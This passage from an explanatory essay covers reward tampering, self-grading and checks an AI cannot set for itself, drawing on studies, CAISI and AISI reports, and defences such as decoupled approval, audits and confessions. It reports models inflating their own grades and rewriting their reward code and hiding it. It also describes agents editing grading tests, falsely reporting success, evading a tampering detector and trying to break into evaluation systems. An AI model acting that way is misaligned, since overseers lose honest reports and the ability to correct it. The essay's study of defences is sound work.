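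|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so the difference between them shows the effect of using the grade as the reward. "Honest" is a slightly misleading name, because training in that condition ignores the grade and so doesn't reward accurate grading.

The largest effect appeared in summarisation. With Llama in the Selfgrade condition, the reward quickly rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the training ignored it. On the other two tasks, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

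Making the grade the reward added about 0.37, so more than half of the 0.92 was present without any reward for high grades. This resembles the overconfidence of agents that are not trained on their grades. If accuracy in the Honest condition was near the control's 0.20, the grades there averaged about 0.75. In that case, the reward raised the grades by about 0.2, and most of the rest of the 0.37 came from worse summaries.

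Africa and Ting's accuracy figures are ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A score of 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was correct. A good summary in different words gets a low score, though a fair reader might give it 0.7. The 0.55 could therefore be partly a mismatch between two scales. The comparison between conditions is safer because it uses the same measure for both, and the fall from 0.20 to 0.05 suggests that the summaries got worse.

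Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks, since inflation in the Selfgrade condition was 0.92 for summaries and only about 0.20 for film reviews. But inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and gives itself full marks every time has an inflation of 0.20. Inflation on film reviews may be low only because the model was accurate, which left it little room to inflate its grade.

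Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. The paper's explanation is that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. That doesn't fit the experiment's design, in which correct answers earned nothing extra. More likely, the model could already do the arithmetic, and training put little pressure on it to answer differently.

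The experiment is good evidence that a model will learn to tamper during training when tampering is as easy as writing a higher number. It is weaker evidence about larger models or tampering that takes several steps. Africa and Ting also warn that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough if the model understands how people will use the grade, because a high grade could still affect whether they deploy the model.

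### Judging plans by the present reward function

The lemma is about an agent that pursues whatever reward it will receive. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse a different design, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Suppose the clinic's agent considers editing the scoring program so that every patient counts as attended. A standard agent predicts that the edit will lead to high scores, so it makes the edit. An agent with the other design predicts what the patients would do after the edit and scores that prediction with the current program. The edit would not make more patients attend, so it would not raise that score.

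Let *R*(*S*; θ) be the score for a state of the world *S* when the scoring program has settings θ. At time *k*, the standard agent maximises the sum over future times *t* of

*R*(*S*ₜ; θₜ)

while the other agent maximises the sum of

*R*(*S*ₜ; θₖ)

The second formula keeps today's settings for every future state. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function may still have an incentive to interfere, depending on how it plans for its own later choices. In one example, an agent moves objects around a grid. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks, although the designers want diamonds. Passing a user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares lets the agent alter the rewards. A standard agent alters them so that both rocks and diamonds are valuable, then collects both. A current-reward-function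 agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or alter the rewards, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

So only the first version resists repair. Everitt and colleagues prove that the second has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and the rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first condition could fail if other people can inspect the reward function, since the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

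This design doesn't solve the clinic's problem, because the agent can leave the scoring program alone and write false entries in the log that the program reads. Today's program would give full marks to a plan to do this. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the *inputs* to the reward function, and compare it to taping pictures of diamonds to a camera lens. Africa and Ting's self-grade is an especially simple case, because the input is a number that the model writes.

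One of the two remedies that Everitt and colleagues discuss for corrupted inputs is a scoring program that considers the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It could then withhold the reward for an entry that the agent wrote without reading the front desk's list. They show that a suitable scoring program exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But their argument uses a program that rewards only that policy, and anyone who knew the policy could usually program the agent to follow it directly.

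Bill Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which is to score what the agent believes about the world. An agent that believes patient 731 stayed at home would then gain nothing by writing "attended". The scoring program must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and current probes of language models are not reliable enough for that.

These designs also differ from the way developers train language models. Current-reward-function optimisation is a rule for comparing predicted futures, whereas Africa and Ting's training procedure only made text more probable if a high number had followed it. Everitt and colleagues say that turning their principles into practical algorithms is still an important next step.

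### Self-rewarding training

Self-grades can improve a model if training uses them differently. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) began with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five, three times. They averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. They repeated the process once, with the improved model as the judge.

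| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One round of self-grading | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became better at answering and slightly better at judging. Its grades didn't inflate because the training used only how they ranked the answers. A model that gave every answer a five would produce only ties, which the researchers discarded. They also trained the model to write the preferred answers, without rewarding it for awarding high grades. The model therefore lacked the always-available action in the lemma.

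A consistent bias can still affect the reward. If the judge favors long answers, long answers will win the comparisons, and the answers here more than doubled in length. GPT-4 decided the win rates and may have the same bias. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models did progressively better against a baseline.

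The improvement didn't extend to mathematics. Accuracy on a set of school-level problems fell from 60.3% before self-grading to 57.7% after two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematical tasks. Training also relied on the human examples at the start and on Claude 2, another company's model, to help decide when to stop each run. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their framework.

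### Training on agreement

A model can grade its own answers to a math problem by how well they agree with each other. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it.

At its best, training on the self-assigned reward roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that from training on the true answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. There the model improved for about 400 to 600 steps, reached about 75% of the final performance from training on true answers, and then collapsed as its self-assigned reward jumped. By the end it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost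 regardless of the problem.

An invented example shows where the early gains can come from. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and the model gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Average accuracy is 0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 20% = 44%. If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model never gives the right answer on the other 40 problems.

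*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging the model to keep trying varied answers, without favoring any of them, can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority.

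This explains why progress stops, but not why a model would give the same answer to every problem. That requires training on one problem to affect the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this coupling and finds a sharp threshold in the number of problems, beyond which training collapses. Models that started confident never collapsed, even in much longer training. The theory can rank training runs by risk, but its predictions from the start of training were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

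Giving the same answer to every problem is the tampering action in the lemma, since it earns full marks whatever the problem. The gain from doing so is 1 − *r*, which is small on easy problems, where honest attempts already agree with one another, and large on hard ones, where they disagree and *r* is low. Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse sooner on harder data, and they delayed it considerably by training only on the easiest third of the problems.

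They found two other remedies. One was to keep true answers for 1% of the problems and stop training when accuracy on those peaked. The other was to use the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. Training on fixed labels was stable and worked about as well as updating the labels during training. A model that gives every problem the same answer earns little reward under this method, because the labels differ from problem to problem.

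On a test of only 30 problems, the model settled on one answer for each problem and accuracy stayed high. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise finds these rewards useful on small, specialised sets of problems. It also reports steadier improvement when a model checks its answers by a method that is easier than producing them, such as substituting a solution back into an equation. Agreement has no such link to the truth, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says it gives "no independent guarantee of correctness".

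Researchers differ on how much damage a collapse does. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that majority-vote training left most of the model's reasoning intact and mainly corrupted the final answer, so scores on other kinds of task hardly changed. But Shafayat and colleagues, who used only one model, saw the text before the answer become gibberish. The difference may come from the model or from how long training continued after the collapse.

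### Revising until the judge is pleased

A self-grade can mislead in the same way without any training. Suppose the clinic's agent drafts a reminder, grades it, rewrites it using its own comments, and repeats until the grade is high enough. The model's parameters don't change, but each rewrite moves the text toward whatever the agent grades highly.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested such a loop on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge, both with the same written criteria. The author revised each essay five times. Human readers with a background in the humanities then scored every version by the same criteria. Three readers scored each version, and no reader saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

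With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers', which fell at the last revision. The two sets of scores continued to rise together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the readers' scores either stopped improving after one revision or later fell. GPT-4 also gave inflated grades, but the readers' scores were rising again by the end.

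A third copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the readers', so the model could grade these essays reasonably well. The gap between the judge's scores and the readers' came from the judge's part in the loop. Pan and colleagues found a clear gap when author and judge saw the same number of past drafts. They found no statistically significant gap when the numbers differed, though with only 23 essays they could have missed a modest one. They suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The judge may also raise its grade because it can see that the author followed its advice.

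The loop can also go wrong when the grade comes from running a program. In an earlier study at the company Weco AI, reprinted in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve an easily computed test score. In 73.8% of the attempts to speed up code for graphics chips, and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems, the test score improved without any gain on the real task. These agents didn't grade themselves, so removing the self-grade doesn't by itself make the loop safe.

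### What a model learns from gaming its reward

An agent that learns to write false entries in one log may also cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model in a series of settings where it could cheat. In the early ones, it earned reward by echoing a user's political views. In later ones, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. Finally, the researchers tested the model in a setting where it had not been trained, giving it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

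The model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in seven of those 45. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both models could edit the code, but only the one with experience of easier cheating did, which shows why the lemma needs an agent that can find the tampering action.

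Anthropic set up the experiment to make tampering possible. The researchers rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan. They made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave.

Adding training to make the model helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Retraining it to stop flattering users reduced the tampering substantially, but the model still tampered more often than one that had never gone through the series.

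## Building checks that the system cannot set for itself

Retraining reduced tampering in Anthropic's experiment but didn't end it, so in addition to training, the clinic needs checks that the agent can't set for itself. Each check takes resources and misses something, so the clinic needs several.

### Fix the success condition first

Suppose a patient asks to move her appointment from Tuesday to Friday. Before the agent starts, somebody writes down that the booking system should end up with one appointment for her on Friday and none on Tuesday. When the agent stops, ordinary software checks the booking system against this condition. The software also stores the agent's claim that it moved the appointment, but the grade depends only on what the booking system contains.

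One developer used this method in 2026 to test a browser agent on four simple web tasks, running each of two models 20 times per task. The developer fixed the success condition before each run, never showed it to the agent, and checked the page afterwards. The table gives the number of false successes.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a target number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
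| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete items until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false successes in 160 runs. Five more runs hit the step limit before the agent reached a conclusion. The agent never reported that it had failed, so someone who read only its reports would have seen no sign of trouble.

Results from an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, show why the check should come at the end. In 34 of 89 runs, the model logged in correctly, clicked the "Logout" link that had just appeared, and then reported success. If the check had tested only whether the agent had logged in at some point, all 34 runs would have passed.

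These numbers are weak evidence about agents in general. They come from one person's test of small models on a few easy tasks, and nobody else has repeated it. When nearly every run of a task fails, a faulty success condition may also be part of the cause. The agent could report some failures, though. Mistral Small did so in 18 of 20 runs when the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through.

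The developer's software had faults too. One script looked for a pattern only in failed runs, so it could not have found the pattern in a successful one. Another version leaked a warning into the agent's instructions. A clinic should therefore test its checker on deliberately broken bookings before trusting it with real ones.

The main drawback is the staff time needed to write a condition for each kind of task and keep it up to date. The software also tests only what the condition covers. If the condition requires only a Friday appointment, the agent can leave the Tuesday one in place and still pass, and another patient misses out on the Tuesday slot.

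### Why the evaluator's intent decides

A check on the state of the world can pass even when the agent has done something quite different from the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found cases of this in its own tests. Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used language models to search the logs of past tests for cheating.

In one of the tests, CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a particular known flaw. The scorer checks for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding. This passed the check but didn't show whether the model could exploit the flaw. At least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs contained a success of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, at least 0.2% of logs contained a success that came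 from gaming the grader, and 0.1% contained one that came from looking up newer code.

Hamin and Edelman count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and its implementation, in a way that undermines the measurement. The agent doesn't have to break a written rule or know that it has done anything wrong. NIST explains that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

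People use a test score as evidence about something outside the test. A manager who wants to know whether a model can exploit software flaws can't find out from a server crash, even if the model caused it unintentionally. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, since a model that does the intended task may score lower than one that uses a loophole.

The evaluator then has to state the intent. CAISI found that its own instructions had sometimes failed to do so. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up any further information about the flaw, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. Under the new rules, agents may download the source code but may not consult published analyses of the flaw, and an attempt fails if it brings the server down by another route.

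The clinic should be equally explicit. Its condition might be that a patient saw a clinician, and its rules might exclude any attendance where the agent threatened to release the patient's slot. No list of rules will cover everything, so somebody still has to read some of the logs.

### Keep the record and the grader out of reach

Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code from its own rules, and a clinic can do much the same with ordinary computer permissions. The agent can request a change to a booking, but separate software makes the change and writes the log entry. Only the front desk can edit the arrivals list. The grading program runs under an account that the agent can't use.

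CAISI found that five models had edited the tests used to grade them on SWE-bench Verified, for instance by changing the expected outputs or skipping tests that failed. None of these edits worked, because the scoring system restores the original tests before it grades the code. CAISI also suggests adding tests that are hidden from the agent. If an agent has written code that returns the right answer only for the values in the visible tests, a hidden test with other values will probably expose it.

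Restrictions can also block legitimate work. CAISI's agents mostly used the internet to install software they needed. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but on cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites.

An agent may also look for a way around the restrictions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case in which a setup mistake had made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

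The clinic's agent could raise its score without touching the list. It could text patients, "Please check in at the desk even if you can't stay," and the receptionist would accurately record their arrivals.

### Ask for feedback on a different action

If an agent can still influence its feedback, a developer can try to train it so that it gains nothing from doing so. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this.

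In *decoupled approval*, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. Training then makes the queried action more or less probable according to the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the clinic's agent can either send a reminder, which deserves an approval of 1, or alter the approval file, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score is recorded next. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

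| Training method | Average recorded score for sending a reminder | Average recorded score for altering the file |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

With ordinary feedback, altering the file looks far better than the reminder because it raises its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent alters the file half the time, whichever action it asks about. Both scores therefore rise by 5 on average, and the reminder keeps its true lead of 1.

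In symbols, the recorded approval is

δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′)

where δ(*s*, *k*) is the true approval of query *k* in situation *s*, and *c*(*s*′) is the distortion in the situation *s*′ that follows the action taken. The agent chose *k* independently of that action, so the distortion has the same average for every query. It therefore adds noise to training but no bias, like a badly chosen baseline.

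Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The table shows the results for one family of learning algorithms and for the standard agents.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
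| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval training alone produced much of the improvement. It considers only the next action, so the agent has no reason to go out of its way to reach the blocks. Agents trained this way still tampered when they passed the blocks on their way to the apples. Adding decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. With a second kind of learning algorithm, decoupling helped less, cutting tampering from 26% to 12%.

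The detector caught all the tampering when the researchers tested it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, though this also fails if the agent has already learned to evade it.

Their mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the approval of every action by the same amount, which they admit is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only their own approval. For example, the clinic's agent might send the manager a message that argues persuasively for sending such messages.

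The method also needs accurate approval. In the experiment, a program that had learned from the true rewards provided it. A person in that role would have to make many judgments about actions that never happened, which is harder than judging results.

### Audit a random sample

Software can check whether an appointment has moved, but not whether the agent answered a patient's question correctly. For claims that software can't check, the clinic can have a person check a random sample. The clinic should draw the sample after the agent has filed its claims, so the agent can't take more care over the ones it knows will be checked.

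Suppose the agent makes 2,000 claims in a month, and a nurse checks 100 of them and finds 7 false. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 3% to 14%, or roughly 60 to 280 false claims. At three minutes each, the 100 checks take five hours. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many checks.

Even if an audit of 100 claims finds none that are false, the true rate of false claims could still be about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no false claims about 5% of the time.

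Rare problems are even harder to find by sampling. If one claim in 500 is false, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including any, and the nurse would need to check about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one. CAISI therefore uses language models to read its logs in full. It started with model reviewers that flagged too much, had people check what they flagged, and then refined the instructions. The models did much better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

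A clinic that does this should still check some of the claims the reviewer lets through. If the reviewer flags 100 of the 2,000 claims and a nurse finds nothing wrong in a random 100 of the other 1,900, those 1,900 could still include more than 50 false claims. The nurse should also look at a few patients about whom the agent claimed nothing, because checking claims can't reveal what the agent left out.

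### How often to audit

Audits can also discourage false claims, provided that being caught costs the agent something. Suppose an honest report of failure earns 0, a false claim of success earns 1 if nobody catches it, and a false claim that somebody catches costs 9. If the clinic audits each claim with probability *p*, and an audit always finds the truth, a false claim earns on average

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*

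This is negative only when *p* is above 0.1, so the clinic has to audit more than 10% of claims. If an audit catches only 80% of the false claims it examines, the threshold rises to 12.5%.

This calculation is for an agent that knows its claim is false. Agents are often unsure, and an audit rate just above 10% would hardly discourage them from guessing. Suppose the agent thinks its claim has a probability *q* of being true, and a true claim earns 1. Claiming success then pays on average whenever

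*q* > 1 − 1/(10*p*)

If the clinic audits 20% of claims, the system gains by claiming success whenever the chance of success is above 50%. Even if the clinic audits every claim, a 91% chance is enough to make claiming success worthwhile.

Raising the penalty lets the clinic audit less, but it also makes hiding a failure more valuable, and Uesato's detector shows what training can do with such an incentive. The penalty must also fall on something that can change in response. If nobody retrains the agent, the clinic could write the penalty into its contract with the supplier, which can change the agent. The low rate of false success in the phone company tasks is only a hint that agents report more honestly simply because somebody can check.

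### Score the stated confidence

The clinic can get more information by asking the system for a probability of success instead of "done". It then needs a scoring rule that gives the system its best expected score when it reports its actual estimate. One such rule is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

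Suppose the true chance of success is 0.6. An agent that says 1 scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.4. If it says 0.6, the average is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

No other forecast does better. For a true chance *q* and a forecast *f*, the average score is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and the first term is smallest when *f* equals *q*. Rules with this property are called *proper scoring rules*. Leaving out the square would ruin it. With the plain difference, saying 1 would cost 0.4 and saying 0.6 would cost 0.48, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

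The second term in the formula is a problem if the agent can affect the outcome. It is 0.24 when the chance of success is 0.6, and zero when failure is certain. Suppose patient 731 has a 60% chance of attending if the agent does its best. The agent could instead cancel her appointment, forecast a 0% chance that she attends, and get a perfect score. It would also be perfectly calibrated, because the events it forecast at 0% never happened. So if the clinic scores the agent only on its forecasts, the agent may score better by making sure it fails than by trying to get patients to attend.

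Rewarding the outcome as well can fix this, if the reward is large enough. Suppose the clinic gives the agent 1 for each attendance and subtracts the Brier score. With honest forecasts, the average total is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², which always rises with the chance of success. Trying then earns an average of 0.36, and cancelling earns 0. But if an attendance is worth only 0.2, trying earns 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12, so cancelling is again the better choice.

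All of this requires accurate records of outcomes. If those records come from the agent's own log, the agent can forecast 100% every time and record that it was right.

### Reward confessions separately

Another approach is to reward honesty separately from performance on the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report, called a *confession*, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

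Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. The model gets an extra reward for admitting to an offence and keeps whatever it gained from it, unlike somebody who turns himself in to the police.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this but still put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. In its confession, it stated that the counts were wrong.

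Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it broke instructions. The model would have concealed about one violation in nine if it broke instructions in 40% of cases, but nearly half if it broke them in 10%.

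In a second, more informative experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this grader in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth, with evidence, is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the grader. This would also explain why the training worked without anybody labelling which answers had followed the instructions. But it is an assumption, and a more capable model might find it easy to invent such a story.

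The work, which OpenAI calls a proof of concept, used little data and computing power. When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it hadn't detected its error. So confessions can't help much when the clinic's agent mistakenly reports moving an appointment that is still on Tuesday.

AISI got less encouraging results when it asked several recent models about attempts to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a real misunderstanding. These results suggest that asking an agent whether it cheated is not enough, although AISI was not testing OpenAI's method.

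If the clinic wants to use confessions to decide what to audit, it would have to keep the audit results out of the agent's main reward. If a confession leads to an audit and the audit leads to a penalty, the agent has a reason to stop confessing.

### Fit the judge to verified results

Audits also produce a set of runs whose true outcomes are known, which the clinic can use to improve a judge model. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RubricForge that does this by rewriting the judge's instructions.

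The judge starts with a general-purpose *rubric*, a written list of grading criteria, and uses it to grade runs with known results. A language model then reads the cases the judge got wrong and the right answers, and revises the rubric. The researchers repeated this many times, chose the rubric that did best on a second set of runs, and made no further changes to it. One criterion in the final rubric required the agent to have fulfilled the request and got the user's explicit confirmation.

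They tested the result on 62 customer-service runs, of which 52 had failed.

| Rubric | Failures it wrongly passed | Successes it correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 |
| RubricForge | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 |

That is a third fewer false passes, not the "roughly half" reported in the paper's abstract. In one of the three cases that only the new rubric caught, the booking tool had returned a payment error and the agent had told the customer that the booking was successful. Catching this is encouraging, but three disagreements would all go the same way about one time in four even if the two rubrics were equally good.

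The judge also performed poorly with both rubrics. With the new one, it passed eight runs, six of which had failed, and rejected eight of the ten that had succeeded. Quinn and colleagues argue that the wrong rejections matter less because each only leads to a retry. At the clinic, though, a retry could mean a second booking or another text to someone who has already answered.

These results come from one small model, with seven billion parameters, that was both the agent and the judge. A stronger judge might do better, but the clinic would still need verified outcomes to write the rubric and new ones to notice when the rubric has stopped working, as with any other proxy.

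### When the second model makes the same mistakes

A clinic might hope to avoid much of this work by trusting several judge models when they agree, which works well only if the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judge models and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two.

This may sound small, but it matters a great deal for a panel. If *n* equally accurate judges have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the noise as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

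*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 between them are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five.

The same correlation makes a second judge less useful as a check. If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong in about 3% of cases.

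Choosing better models doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or a basic design.

Choosing a different kind of judge is not enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised decision model, even when run at higher effort. Some of these apparent errors may come from the reference answers, because the human raters who supplied them sometimes disagreed with one another or followed unwritten conventions.

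Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis had ignored errors the judges shared. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and identify the mistakes the judges have in common. The clinic's audited claims could serve as that set. Checking the judges this way makes it more useful to have several of them, but somebody still has to establish the truth in at least some cases.

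### When nobody knows the right answer

When nobody can verify the judges' verdicts, disagreement between judges is still informative. Suppose one judge passes 90 of the agent's 100 answers to patients and another passes 60. They must disagree on at least 30 answers, and each time one of them is wrong, because the verdict is yes or no. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one judge has made 15 or more.

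*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning into a logic for finding every evaluation of the judges that is consistent with their answers, including evaluations in which the judges make the same errors. Such a method can prove that something is wrong but not that everything is right, because two judges who agree about all 100 answers may both be wrong about all of them.

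The clinic can often replace an uncheckable claim with something narrower that staff or software can confirm. No audit could confirm the entry "attendance secured" for patient 731, but software can confirm that the agent sent her a message, and the front desk can confirm that she came. If neither these checks nor a randomised trial can settle a claim, such as whether the agent's answer reassured a worried patient, the clinic can ask some of the patients or record the claim as "unverified".

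## Judging AI developers' figures on work done by AI

Many of the figures that AI developers publish about their own systems' work could be labelled "unverified". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Outsiders can't sample a company's records, but they can ask what outcome a figure is about, what it is compared with, what was counted in place of the outcome, and who did the grading. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released several such figures in 2026.

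### Code written by Claude

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026 into the software it runs, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic traces four fifths of its merged lines of code to Claude. People typed less than the remaining fifth, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and automatic tools produced some of the others. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

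Most readers probably want to know how much of the work Claude has taken over. Its share of lines is a poor proxy for that, because some of its lines replaced engineers' own and others are code that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest would be 0.8 times that output. The published figures therefore don't show whether engineers now write more code themselves or less.

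Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also says it doesn't reward staff for how many lines they write, which removes one of the pressures Campbell described. It says it uses internal data because public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Whether the code works is a separate question. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also graded the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Judge models can favour their own kind of output, and a session can count as a success because the engineer didn't notice a mistake. The 50-point rise is more believable than the 76% level, because a constant bias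 in the judge would affect both the earlier and later figures.

In another test, Anthropic did check its judge for bias. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't simply favor the AI. The 64% still doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked those moments for the researchers' mistakes.

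### The R&D Automation Index

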